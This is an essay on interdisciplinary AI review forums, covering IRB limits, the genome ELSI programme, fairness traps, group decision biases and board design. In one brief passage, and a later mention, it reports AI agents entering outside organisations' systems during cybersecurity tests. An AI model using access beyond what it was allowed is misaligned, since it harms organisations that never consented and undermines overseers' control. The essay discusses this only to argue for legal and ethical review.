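# Interdisciplinary review forums in AI research: bringing ethics, law and sociology into engineering decisions

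## What these review forums are and where they came from

An interdisciplinary review forum is a standing body with members from several disciplines that examines AI projects and advises or decides on them. Engineers usually sit on it alongside non-technical reviewers, whose expertise is in ethics, law, social science or the humanities. There are three main forms. A review board examines projects one at a time, often at a gate, a point such as funding or release that a project cannot pass until the review is complete. An advisory council discusses products and policies with an organisation's management, which may decline its advice. An embedded ethicist works inside an engineering team during the project and serves the same purpose, though one person is not strictly a standing body.

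At Stanford University, six professors from computer science, education and psychology applied for a large grant to build AI tutoring systems and test them online and in schools. Their proposal went to Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, a faculty panel that has to finish its work before an AI funding programme releases its grants. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel's three concerns. Schools might use the tutors to justify cutting teachers' jobs. The training data might leave out the communities that most needed help. And a system rewarded for keeping learners engaged over the long term could do best by concentrating on pupils who were likely to stay anyway, at the expense of groups with high dropout rates.

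In response to the first worry, the researchers said they would design their systems for use with a teacher in the room. For the second, they put a specialist in inclusive education in charge and committed to testing whether the system worked across diverse groups. For the third, they replied that answering the question was a goal of the research and promised to involve experts in educational equity throughout. The panel passed the project. This account comes from the people who designed the board, and it covers only what the researchers planned to do. The third commitment is less firm than the first two, which someone could later check.

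### What a forum is not

Several other bodies do work that overlaps with this. A technical safety team develops and tests ways to make a system behave as its developers intend, and a red team attacks the system to find how it fails or how someone could abuse it. Both would normally accept the tutoring system's specification as given and would be unlikely to ask what schools will do with their teachers once they have the system.

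An outside auditor measures a system against some standard. The audits that Bernstein and colleagues discuss produce controlled, repeatable evidence of a fault, for instance that gender-recognition software is especially inaccurate for women with dark skin. Gardner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI*, considered AI auditing immature but highly likely to become a standard requirement. A system that passes an audit can still be harmful, since even unbiased facial recognition would help an authoritarian state track down dissidents.

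A forum has the most to do where no rule exists yet, whereas a compliance office checks that the organisation obeys existing rules. A regulator has legal power over organisations and uses it on the public's behalf. Forum members ordinarily have no such authority, however expert they are. Thomas Murray, who sat on an early ethics body for genetics, wrote in a 1992 passage that Hanna (1995) reprints that experts can clarify issues, but they "lack the moral and political authority to decide what ought to be done".

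Advice can still stop a project. Gardner and colleagues report that in 2020, on the advice of its ethics committee, West Midlands Police in England suspended a system for predicting the most serious violence. The system was part of a £10 million programme with Home Office funding.

It also matters that a forum is a standing body. In 2016 the ethicist Wendell Wallach brought computer scientists, philosophers, legal scholars and others together for two workshops on AI at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. *Silo Busting in AI Research* (Davey, 2016) reports that Wallach wanted the first workshop to open people's minds and did not expect concrete strategies from it. Such meetings may well make people better reviewers, but participants don't review a particular project or have to return to it six months later.

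### Why existing ethics committees leave a gap

Universities already have ethics committees for research, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States. Other countries have similar bodies. The American system rests on the Belmont Report of 1979, a reaction to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and on the Common Rule, the federal regulation that turns the report's principles into procedure. According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an IRB can approve a study, require changes or disapprove it. These powers are strong, but they cover a narrow field. The board checks that researchers minimise risks to participants, select them fairly, obtain their informed consent and protect their privacy.

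An AI project can fall outside the rule in several ways. The rule applies to research on human subjects that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, so it often doesn't cover a company that trains a model with its own money. A human subject is a living person with whom the researcher interacts or intervenes, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A study of an algorithm may involve no such person. Even when the data come from people, the rule exempts the reuse of identifiable information that is publicly available. It also exempts reuse where the researchers record the information so that nobody can readily identify the people, and do not contact or re-identify them. Much of what AI researchers collect from the public web seems to qualify for exemption.

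Another limit applies even when a study has participants. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a board weighing a study's risks "should not consider possible long-range effects" of applying its findings, such as effects on public policy. Bernstein and colleagues attribute this sentence to the definition of human subjects research, but it appears in the criteria for approving a study, so it applies to studies that IRBs do review. An IRB reviewing the tutoring trial with real pupils could examine the consent forms and the handling of the pupils' data, but not the future of teaching jobs.

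Bernstein and colleagues conclude that most AI research escapes IRB review. They base this on practice, chiefly at Stanford, rather than on a count, but the text of the regulation makes it easy to believe.

*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by SACHRP, a federal committee that advises HHS, recommends that IRBs also identify and try to minimise risks to living people whom a study exposes to harm, even if they are not its subjects. A pedestrian near a trial of a self-driving car would presumably count, but it is much harder to see how a profession that shrinks ten years later because of the research would. The forums deal mainly with this second kind of harm, called societal risk, which is possible harm to a society or to groups in it, as distinct from harm to a study's participants.

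### The genome project's ethics programme

The idea of paying ethicists, lawyers and social scientists to work alongside a large technical project is older than the current concern about AI. The best-known early example is the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003 and aimed to map and sequence human DNA. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure and the first head of the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced in October 1988 that part of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. According to *Self-Critical Federal Science*, he did so unilaterally, in reply to a reporter's question.

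The result was the programme on ethical, legal and social implications, or ELSI. According to Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, the NIH genome centre gave the programme 3% of its budget at first and 5% from 1991, while the Department of Energy, the other agency in the project, gave a steady 3%. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum at the NIH. By 2020 the programme was spending about $22 million a year. Most of the money went to research grants, while a working group of outside experts set priorities and developed policy options.

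Critics persistently complained that all this had little influence on the science. Hanna, writing while the project was still under way, thought the programme's basic flaw was that it had no authority to affect policy and no clear way to get its findings to people who did. She also found no evidence that the working group had ever directly addressed the project's effect on science itself. The only grant on that subject was $100,000 in 1992 to study relations between universities and industry in genetics. Yet disputes over gene patents and conflicts of interest would soon contribute to Watson's resignation. Judith Swazey, whom Hanna quotes, feared that scientists would come to see the ethics work as "basically irrelevant appendages" to the real work.

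Whether Watson intended this is unclear. Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the working group, reported him as saying, "I wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". But Andrews had fallen out with the programme by the time she published the remark, and people who had worked closely with Watson told Hanna that he sincerely believed in the need for ethical analysis. The events of 1996 are better evidence. Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned, citing interference in the group's budget and position statements. Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then commissioned an evaluation, which recommended restructuring the group. The remaining members resigned, and the group's advisory role was over by 1997. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins meant to curb its independence.

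The programme did have effects. Dolan and colleagues say ELSI research contributed to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, better consent forms for genomic studies and NIH policies on sharing genomic data. (Dolan works at a centre that the programme funds, so this is a friendly account.) These achievements mostly concern what others may do with genetic information, or how researchers treat participants and their data. None is an example of a review changing a sequencing project, which is what a review forum is supposed to do.

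### Europe and the dilemma of control

European governments also reserved part of their research budgets for ethical, social and legal study. Dolan and colleagues record that in 2001 the Dutch government earmarked 4% of a €189 million genomics programme for this purpose, and that Norwegian programmes in biotechnology and nanotechnology have allocated 2–5%. The European Commission later took a broader approach in Horizon 2020, its research funding programme for the years up to 2020, by making "responsible research and innovation" a theme for the whole programme. The theme covered public engagement, open access, gender, ethics and science education, though in practice one sub-programme was responsible for it. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) offered a framework for addressing social and ethical concerns and described its application to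 a single geoengineering research project.

Part of the motivation was a problem of timing. *Responsible research and innovation*, an analysis of how that idea entered policy, lists among its causes a continuing anxiety over what David Collingridge called the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Preventing a technology from doing harm requires knowing about the harm while the technology can still be changed, which is rarely possible. When change is easy, too little is known about the consequences to justify it, and by the time they are plain, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this later difficulty to people and institutions adjusting their behaviour around the technology, and to obstruction by those with an interest in keeping it.

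"Dilemma" may be too strong a word. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that this is a true dilemma and proposes to do justice to both sides of it. But the dilemma describes what happened in the genome programme well. Dolan and colleagues cite critics who accused ELSI scholars of "speculative ethics", meaning recommendations based on possible and probably exaggerated harms. When the programme set out to gather evidence first, it was too slow. In April 1991 the genome centre invited proposals for pilot studies of carrier testing for cystic fibrosis, and eight institutions started work in 1992 with a total of $1 million. By early 1993, Hanna reports, the price of the test had dropped sharply, it could detect 90–95% of carriers, and much of the debate had subsided. She expected the studies to improve counselling but not to hold back routine screening.

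A forum for AI projects has to choose its place on the same curve. Bernstein and colleagues argue for reviewing projects early, before researchers have settled on their data, models and evaluation methods. It is easy to design a tutoring system around having a teacher in the room while the system is still a proposal, but it would be much harder once schools had bought the product and rearranged their staffing. Reviewing that early also meant the panel was guessing about job losses, and the researchers could point to work that ranked teachers among the workers AI was least likely to displace.

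### Microsoft Research and the move into AI

Tsai (2015) pointed out in *Disrupting IRB* that industrial laboratories are not subject to the same requirements as universities and may have no process for ethics review. Microsoft Research set up an ethics review programme in 2013. Tsai described how its staff surveyed 358 research papers to build a framework of the methods that web researchers use, designed a submission system around the framework and evaluated the system with 14 users.

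Accounts of the programme's scope differ somewhat. Bernstein and colleagues say that it applies an anthropological lens to the effects of research on communities and societies, so many more projects need review than under an IRB's rules. Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB* describes a narrower programme, which helps teams that plan to work with people or people's data in academic research to protect participants. The programme also supports an IRB, registered with HHS since 2017, and gives researchers a list of questions about the potential impacts of using a dataset. On Microsoft's description, it looks closer to an IRB inside a company than to a forum on societal risk.

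Stanford's designers nonetheless name it as an inspiration, which is somewhat at odds with their claim to have introduced the first institutional process for considering AI ethics. Their more distinctive contribution was probably linking review to grant money, which gave every applicant a reason to take part, even those with no particular interest in ethics. For companies, where research grants are not the main constraint, they suggest tying review to another scarce resource, such as approval to hire interns or permanent staff.

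## Deciding whether a project needs reviewers from outside engineering

Review takes time from the reviewers and the project team, so a team should have some reason to think its engineers would miss something on their own. People usually give four reasons to expect this. Harm often comes from how people use a system and not from the model. Deciding what "safe" means is partly a moral and legal question. Some safety methods depend on how well people judge. And people with different training overlook different things. These arguments are not equally good, and one of them supports hiring social scientists, not setting up a forum.

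### Harm that arises in use

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) give the fullest version of the argument about use in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, which criticises research that tries to make machine learning fair by building fairness into the model. Computer scientists learn early to treat a system as a black box, described by its inputs and outputs, and to ignore what surrounds it. Selbst and colleagues think this habit fails for fairness because fairness is a property of courts or employers, not of the software they use. They describe five "abstraction traps", using the running example of the risk score that many American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. The score predicts, for instance, how likely the defendant is to miss a court date.

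The framing trap is considering only part of a system when the whole system has to be fair. A developer might guarantee that racial disparity in a risk score for defendants stays below some limit, but that guarantee extends to court decisions only if judges follow the score, and they often don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score rates 30% of black defendants and 30% of white defendants as high risk. If judges detain everyone with a high score, and also one in ten of the black defendants with a low score, they detain 37% of black defendants and 30% of white ones. The court then treats the two groups unequally, even though the developer's claim about the score is still true.

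The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting that differs in ways its designers did not consider. Programmers value reusable code and can use the same classification method to predict loan defaults or reoffending, but concerns about fairness can differ even between two court jurisdictions. Selbst and colleagues cite earlier work by the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied why light bulbs and generators developed in France failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how rural villages might share a generator, or how people there paid for electricity.

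The formalism trap is treating a formula as the whole meaning of a social concept such as fairness. In a dispute over a risk score called COMPAS, journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between groups, while its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was equally accurate for each group. Both sides can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in one group would reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. A score flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group would reoffend. In the first group, it flags 50 people, including 10 of the 50 who would not reoffend. In the second, it flags 20 people, including 4 of the 80 who would not. Someone who would not reoffend therefore has a 20% chance of being wrongly flagged in the first group, but a 5% chance in the second.

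Mathematics can expose this conflict but can't determine which standard matters more. Selbst and colleagues point out that the answer depends on the setting. When an employer screens CVs, a false positive leads to an extra interview, whereas in a criminal court it can keep someone in jail. Legal judgments also depend on more than outcomes. American regulators have an 80% rule for comparing how different groups fare in hiring, but failing it is only the first step in a discrimination case. The court then asks whether the hiring test was relevant to the job and whether the employer refused a less discriminatory one that worked equally well.

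The ripple effect trap is overlooking how people change their behaviour once a tool is introduced. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they dislike a private company's influence, and either reaction may change as they get used to it. In sentencing, a score for dangerousness may also push judges towards locking people up to prevent crime, because that is the only one of at least seven recognised purposes of punishment that has a number attached.

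The solutionism trap, the last one, is failing to ask whether to build the tool at all. Selbst and colleagues suggest first finding out whether missing a court date mostly reflects poverty. If so, help with transport might do more good than a better prediction.

The traps are based on a way of evaluating a system in three layers. Engineers first check whether the model's outputs match the labels in its data, then whether the data and labels are biased, and finally what happens when people and institutions act on the outputs. A system can do well on the first two checks and still do harm.

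This is convincing, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't compare projects that had social scientists with projects that didn't. Its advice is also mainly for designers, who should widen what they study to include at least one social element as well as the technical ones, though Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can include everything. An engineer who spent a month watching bail hearings might do this as well as a sociologist. So the argument shows that somebody has to study the setting, but not that it must be a non-technical reviewer. It also has little force for work with no particular intended use, such as a faster way of multiplying matrices.

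### Deciding what "safe" means

An engineer can test whether a system meets a safety specification, but somebody has to write the specification first. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues consider a developer who wants a system to reflect the preferences of many people. Formal methods exist for combining preferences, but they can't determine who should have a say, how to measure what people want, or how to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

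The last of these can change which design a developer chooses. In an invented example, one chatbot design benefits 90 users by 1 point each and harms 10 users by 5 points each, for a total of +40. Another benefits all 100 users by 0.3 points each, for a total of +30. A developer who adds up the points will choose the first design, one who refuses to make any group worse off will choose the second, and more testing won't settle which choice is right.

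There is some evidence that people outside a company would choose different rules for its models than staff do, but that the choice has little effect on the models' measured behaviour. At a November 2023 meeting at Stanford between researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described a project on "constitutions", the written principles that the company uses in training its models (Valenzuela and Harding, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). Staff had previously written them. The project asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to vote on rules and propose their own, and kept those with enough agreement. The public's list differed significantly from the staff's, but models trained on the two lists performed equally well, and the one trained on the public's list was only slightly less biased on a standard test. One worry in the audience was that keeping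 only the rules with broad agreement would favour majority views.

The same report describes a more theoretical argument from Dylan Hadfield-Menell, based on a proof he wrote with Simon Zhuang. The proof concerns someone who cares about several independent things but can only optimise a measure that covers some of them. Under mild assumptions, optimising that measure for long enough makes the result arbitrarily bad by that person's own standards, because the process sacrifices what the measure omits to gain more of what it includes. Hadfield-Menell applies the same reasoning to the interests of different people. If a developer leaves a group's interests out of the objective, optimisation eventually harms that group rather than just failing to benefit it. The Stanford panel's worry that an AI tutor would neglect pupils likely to drop out is similar.

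Audience members questioned how well the proof applied to real systems. It assumes that the groups' interests are independent, so the conclusion may not follow if what helps the included group usually helps the excluded one too. The proof is therefore a reason to ask who is missing from the objective, but it can't be used to estimate how much they will suffer.

An ethicist can show a team that it has made a moral choice and whom that choice leaves out, but has no better claim than the engineers to choose on everyone's behalf. Curtis and colleagues put more weight on public deliberation with real power over decisions, which a panel of experts can't supply.

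The case for legal reviewers is more straightforward, since lawyers know things that engineers mostly don't. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 on the Hugging Face incident, and an Anadolu Agency report of July 2026 on Anthropic, describe how AI agents entered the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Engineers can investigate how that happened, but whether the access was unlawful, who is liable for any damage, and what a laboratory owes to an organisation that never consented to the test are questions of law and ethics. Curtis and colleagues had already listed liability for increasingly autonomous systems as an area that needed more research. None of this shows that a forum would have prevented the break-ins, and better isolation of the tests might have done so without legal review.

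### Safety methods that rely on human judgement

Some methods for making AI safe rely on human judgment. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) starts from the common approach of asking people many questions about which outputs are better and training a system on the answers. If people answer badly because they are biased or don't know enough, the system learns from bad answers.

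Irving and Askell's main example is a method called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a person judges which gave the most true and useful information, and the developers train both systems to win. The hypothesis is that the most convincing way to play leads to true and useful answers. This may well hold if the judge is good, because a good judge can follow an argument that he or she could not have thought of. But if the judge likes to hear a prejudice confirmed, a system trained to win will learn to confirm it. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works when the judge's ability is above some threshold and makes things worse when it is below. They call this an intuition, and they did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

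"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed studying debate between AI systems by having people play the debaters, because AI systems could not yet hold such debates. In one prototype, both debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, a single pixel from each. In informal play, the honest player usually won by narrowing the disagreement until one pixel could settle it. In an informal debate on theoretical computer science, however, the lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding. The next attempt allowed a judge to ask questions throughout.

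Language models can now argue at length, which removes much of the reason for using human stand-ins, but the problem of the judge remains. It also affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method in which people's ratings of a model's outputs guide its further training. At the Stanford workshop, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI went through the assumptions developers make when they use this method, such as that people's preferences stay the same over time and don't depend on context. Valenzuela and Harding report his complaint that many researchers never question such assumptions. A psychologist could test them, because they are claims about human psychology.

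I think this is a good argument for hiring social scientists rather than for setting up a forum. Irving and Askell want people who can design careful experiments, and their announcement of the paper on OpenAI's website advertised full-time research posts for social scientists. A forum that meets once a month can notice that a team has assumed its human raters are reliable, but testing that assumption takes months of research, and the team needs someone who can do it.

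### Different blind spots

The argument from blind spots is partly arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that any one reader has a 40% chance of spotting a given risk in a project plan. If two readers' blind spots are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the chance that at least one catches it is 64%. If their blind spots are identical, the chance stays at 40%. Even a weaker reader can add more than a duplicate. A second reader with only a 20% chance of spotting the risk, independent of the first, raises the combined chance to 52%.

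Real readers will fall somewhere between these cases. Two engineers from one team probably share more blind spots than an engineer and a lawyer do, but nobody seems to have measured this for AI projects.

The nearest large body of data comes from European research funding. Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant*, proposals, compared the ethics issues that applicants declared on a checklist with those that outside experts then found. They looked at 4,936 proposals from 2016 to 2019 that had won a place on the funding list, subject to ethics conditions. (The paper's abstract gives 3,546, which is the number of proposals in the other group.)

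| Field | Issues declared by applicants | Issues found by experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 3,719 | 7,652 | 2.1 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2,916 | 6,055 | 2.1 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 1,367 | 4,576 | 3.3 |
| All | 8,002 | 18,283 | 2.3 |

Applicants did better on familiar topics, such as human participants and animals, than on work outside the EU or on environment, health and safety.

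There are several reasons to discount this gap, even though it looks large. Buljan and colleagues left out the 42% of proposals that raised no issues or had already dealt with them, so they compared the two lists only where a disagreement was likely. They treated the experts as correct and had no access to the proposals to check. Declaring an issue also meant writing an extra annex, which may have deterred some applicants. Most of the categories concern protecting participants or complying with rules, so the figures provide little evidence about societal risk.

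Social scientists and humanities scholars also declared fewer than half of the issues that experts found in their proposals, which complicates using this study to argue for mixing disciplines. Being outside the project and knowing what to look for may matter as much as having a different degree. Still, engineers and physical scientists did worst, which is at least consistent with the argument. Stanford's panel has also raised risks that applicants had not listed.

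### Whether the group uses what one member knows

The 64% in the example is based on counting a risk as caught once one reader has spotted it. In a forum, that reader also has to mention it, and the others have to take it seriously. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1980s with an experiment called the hidden profile, in which a group can identify the best choice only if its members combine what each of them knows.

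*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the original version of the experiment, in which groups of four students chose between three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. When every member had read all of these points, 83% of groups chose A.

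Other groups had the same information in total, but the researchers had split it among the members. In one version, each student read only two of A's eight good points and all four of the bad ones, but all four of B's good points and only one of the bad ones. Members could have worked out the full profiles by talking, but groups tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support before the discussion. What members remembered afterwards suggested that talking had preserved their distorted picture of the candidates.

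Stasser and Titus had predicted this for two reasons. People argue for what they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. The second reason follows from the same arithmetic as the example of the two readers, but here it puts the forum at a disadvantage. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four members comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one.

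*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* has an example with three judges that also applies well to project reviews. Suppose there are six reasons to send a project back for changes and three reasons to approve it. All three reviewers know the reasons to approve, but each knows only two of the reasons to send it back. One knows the two legal reasons, another the two sociological ones and the third the two technical ones. Each reviewer sees three reasons to approve and two to send the project back, so each leans towards approval, although the forum as a whole knows six reasons to send it back.

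Later research suggests the effect is large. Lu and colleagues (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was divided among members than when everyone had all of it. Adding people doesn't seem to solve this, since larger groups talked for longer and spent a greater share of the discussion on what everyone knew. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed information given to just one member.

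*Shared Information Bias*, a textbook chapter, cites research in which the bias was stronger when a group wanted to finish quickly, and strongest on ambiguous questions of judgement. A forum faces both conditions when it has to assess societal risk before a funding deadline.

Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale's *Group composition and decision making* is more encouraging for standing bodies. In their experiment with a fictional crime, when everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best, but when members held different clues, groups in which at least two people knew each other did best because they pooled what they had.

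It is uncertain how far this applies to expert reviewers, because four students with a sheet of facts each are not much like a panel whose members know which of them is the lawyer. But the possible loss is large. The two independent readers discussed earlier both spot a given risk 16% of the time, and exactly one of them spots it 48% of the time. If a risk that only one reader has spotted is properly discussed half the time, the forum catches 16% + 24% = 40%, which is no better than one reader alone. A forum that appoints people for their different knowledge therefore needs a way to make them share it, such as collecting written comments from each member before anyone speaks.

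### AI ethics and AI safety on the same forum

A forum may also include two groups who each think the other is worrying about the wrong things. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have argued for years over whose concerns deserve attention and money. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and the safety papers more with anticipating risks from future AI capabilities. The two fields overlapped substantially in their concern with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

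Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the fields deal with each other. They can attack each other's legitimacy, refuse to engage, coexist in separate compartments, or practise what they call "critical bridging", which means working on shared problems while being open about remaining differences. Coexistence is probably the most likely on a forum because it is polite. One member handles fairness, another handles alignment, and nobody examines how the two interact. This arrangement comes close to building in a hidden profile, where members each hold part of the information needed for a good decision but don't combine it.

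The argument for bridging fields is that separate fields rediscover each other's ideas and miss problems that lie between them. But some of their differences concern values and won't go away with more contact, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that bridging may not always be possible or desirable. They also see some use in well-informed confrontation because it can expose hidden assumptions. Their map of the two fields shows where people could work together, but not whether joint work leads to better decisions. It also omits work on AI in law and philosophy journals, because its ethics papers come from only two conferences.

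Valenzuela and Harding record a related concern about AI safety, which Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described as a community with its own terminology, online forums and core texts. This has helped the community grow and share results quickly, but they warn that such a homogeneous group may shut out other voices. A company whose safety staff mostly come from this community therefore has reason to find at least some reviewers elsewhere.

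### The case against, and some replies

Many failures are purely technical, and a forum is no substitute for technical testing. A lawyer will not find a bug in the training code or notice that test questions have leaked into the training data. Managers may also take a forum's approval as a sign that the system works. These are reasons not to send every project to a forum, but they are weaker reasons against reviewing projects like the court risk score, where the software may work exactly as designed.

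A more general worry is the time that reviews take. In the Horizon 2020 study, experts attached 31,720 requirements to the 4,936 proposals, an average of more than six each, and someone had to deal with them all. Buljan and colleagues did not measure the hours involved, but invented figures can show how the time needed to catch a serious risk depends on how common such risks are. Suppose a full review takes 20 person-hours and raises the chance of catching a serious risk from 40% to 64%. If 5% of projects contain such a risk, the forum catches one extra risk in about 83 reviews, which take about 1,700 hours. If half of the projects contain one, it takes about eight reviews and 170 hours. Whether 1,700 hours is too much depends on the harm, but the difference between the two figures is a strong argument for triage, a quick sorting to decide which projects get a full review.

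The objection that the benefits are unproven is the hardest to answer. Buljan and colleagues found that two European funding programmes ran their ethics reviews quite differently, but had no outcome evidence to show which was more effective. They also say that good evidence is lacking on whether supporting and training researchers in ethics works. Defenders of forums can fairly reply that prevented harms are hard to count and that few people have tried, but that reply would justify almost any precaution. Given the uncertainty, it seems more reasonable to limit the effort spent on review, with a short screening for most projects and a full review where the possible harm is serious and falls on people outside the team.

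### Questions for a project team

A team can answer the following questions in an hour or so, preferably with someone from outside the project present.

- Will people make decisions about others on the basis of the system's output? If so, has anyone watched them at work? A team that has tested only the model has not yet looked at where much of the harm may arise.
- Is the system going to a place, profession or population for which nobody designed it? Earlier approval for a different setting should count for little.
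- Does a number in the project stand for something people disagree about, such as fairness, harm or well-being? The team should be able to say who chose it and whose interests it leaves out. If it can't, the project needs a non-technical reviewer.
- Could the project harm people or organisations that have not agreed to take part? This is probably the best single reason for a full review, because they have nobody on the team to speak for them.
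- Does the work raise a legal question that nobody on the team is qualified to answer? If this is the only concern, a lawyer's opinion may be enough.
- Does the safety of the system depend on people rating, judging or supervising it? Then the team needs someone who can run experiments with people, whether or not a forum also reviews the project.
- Has anyone seriously considered a simpler remedy, or not building the system? Teams find this hard to ask about their own work, and an outsider has less to lose by asking it.

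If the answers raise no concerns, ordinary technical review should be enough until the project's purpose or setting changes.

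## Setting the forum's powers and its place in the project

Once an organisation has decided that some projects need outside reviewers, it has to settle when the reviewers see a project, whether the team can avoid them, and what happens when they object. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) list the options for companies that build the most advanced AI systems under five headings: responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. They argue from principle and from a handful of existing boards, without data on which designs reduce harm, and they accept that most of the choices depend on context.

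### When the review happens

A forum can start work before there is a project to review. Schuett and colleagues suggest that it could advise the board of directors on research priorities, partnerships with armed forces, or taking money from investors who care mainly about profit. One piece of advice at this level can affect dozens of projects. But directors weigh many other things in these decisions, and the forum usually can't force them to follow its advice.

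A review of proposals, like the one Stanford requires before it releases grants, comes while the project is still easy to change, but reviewers have to guess how the system will turn out. During development, reviewers have something to test, and the project may have changed since it was proposed. A chatbot that looked harmless as a proposal may have gained a memory of its users, or permission to spend their money. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a programme, started in 2025, that advises teams on new capabilities, such as memory and agents that operate a computer, before the company has a formal policy on them. Review during development matters more now that a system can do harm before anyone releases it. The AI agents that entered outside organisations' systems in 2026 did so during cybersecurity tests, so a forum that met only just before release would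 have been too late.

Schuett and colleagues nevertheless treat the decision to release a model as one of the most important for a forum to influence. By then reviewers have test results and options other than refusal. The company can keep the model on its own servers and check who its customers are, instead of letting anyone download it. It can also release a smaller version first and watch for signs of misuse, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2. An internal review committee at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Influencing a release is difficult, however, because a finished product has a launch date, customers and a team that may have spent a year on it.

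Publication needs separate attention because research findings can help someone do harm even if nobody releases a system. A method for finding useful drugs might also find poisons, and nobody can take back the findings once people have read them. AI conferences check papers for ethical problems at about this stage, when the research is over.

Two short reviews may be better than one long one. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 projects out of 100 have a serious problem. A review of proposals finds 4 of the problems, and each takes a week to fix. A review before release finds 80% of the remaining problems, but each fix takes 12 weeks and managers refuse half of them. Either review alone gets 4 problems fixed, which takes 4 weeks of work after the early review and 48 after the late one. Both together get about 6 fixed in roughly 33 weeks of work. The result depends on late changes being slow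 and easy to refuse, which seems realistic, and it ignores the reviewers' own time.

### Whether teams can avoid it

Voluntary review attracts teams that want help, but it misses teams that aren't interested in the forum or have something to hide from it, and their projects may well be the riskiest. Requiring a full review of every project avoids this problem but takes a lot of time. A common compromise is to require review only when a project meets a stated condition.

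Microsoft's conditions are a good model because they are based on a system's possible effects on people rather than the technology it uses. Its Sensitive Uses programme covers systems whose foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's examples include software that decides who gets healthcare first, safety alerts in industrial workplaces, and cameras in public spaces that could restrict the right to assemble.

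Microsoft reports more than 450 submissions to this programme from July 2025 to June 2026, about nine a week and almost a quarter of all those since 2019. Over 30% of the cases involved AI agents or similar automation, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. A separate process handled nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same period. For these, employees answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that apply. This saves time, but the answers come from people who may want to launch the product. Microsoft says it has added quality checks, which is the right precaution, but it does not report how often they change a classification.

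Such a condition also has to apply to senior management. Companies tend to write review procedures for project teams, but at both OpenAI and Axon the chief executive announced the disputed product himself.

### What a binding decision is

Descriptions of ethics committees often blur the difference between approving a project and commenting on it. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for governing AI, defines an ethics committee as a body that approves and monitors AI projects, and then describes it as giving the project team feedback and guidance. A committee can hold up a project by withholding approval if that approval is required, but if it only gives feedback, the team can proceed without acting on it.

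According to Schuett and colleagues, whether a forum's decisions can legally bind a company depends mainly on the forum's legal structure. An internal forum consists of employees, who understand how the company works and can get information easily, but making their decisions legally binding is very difficult, perhaps impossible. Management can disband the forum, and members who press unwelcome objections have little protection from the consequences. Management can promise not to launch any product without the forum's approval, and this may work well for years, but it can also withdraw the promise.

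An external forum is a separate organisation whose contract with the company can make the forum's decisions binding. The forum still cannot physically stop a release. If the company ignores a decision, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, which a rich company might accept for an important product.

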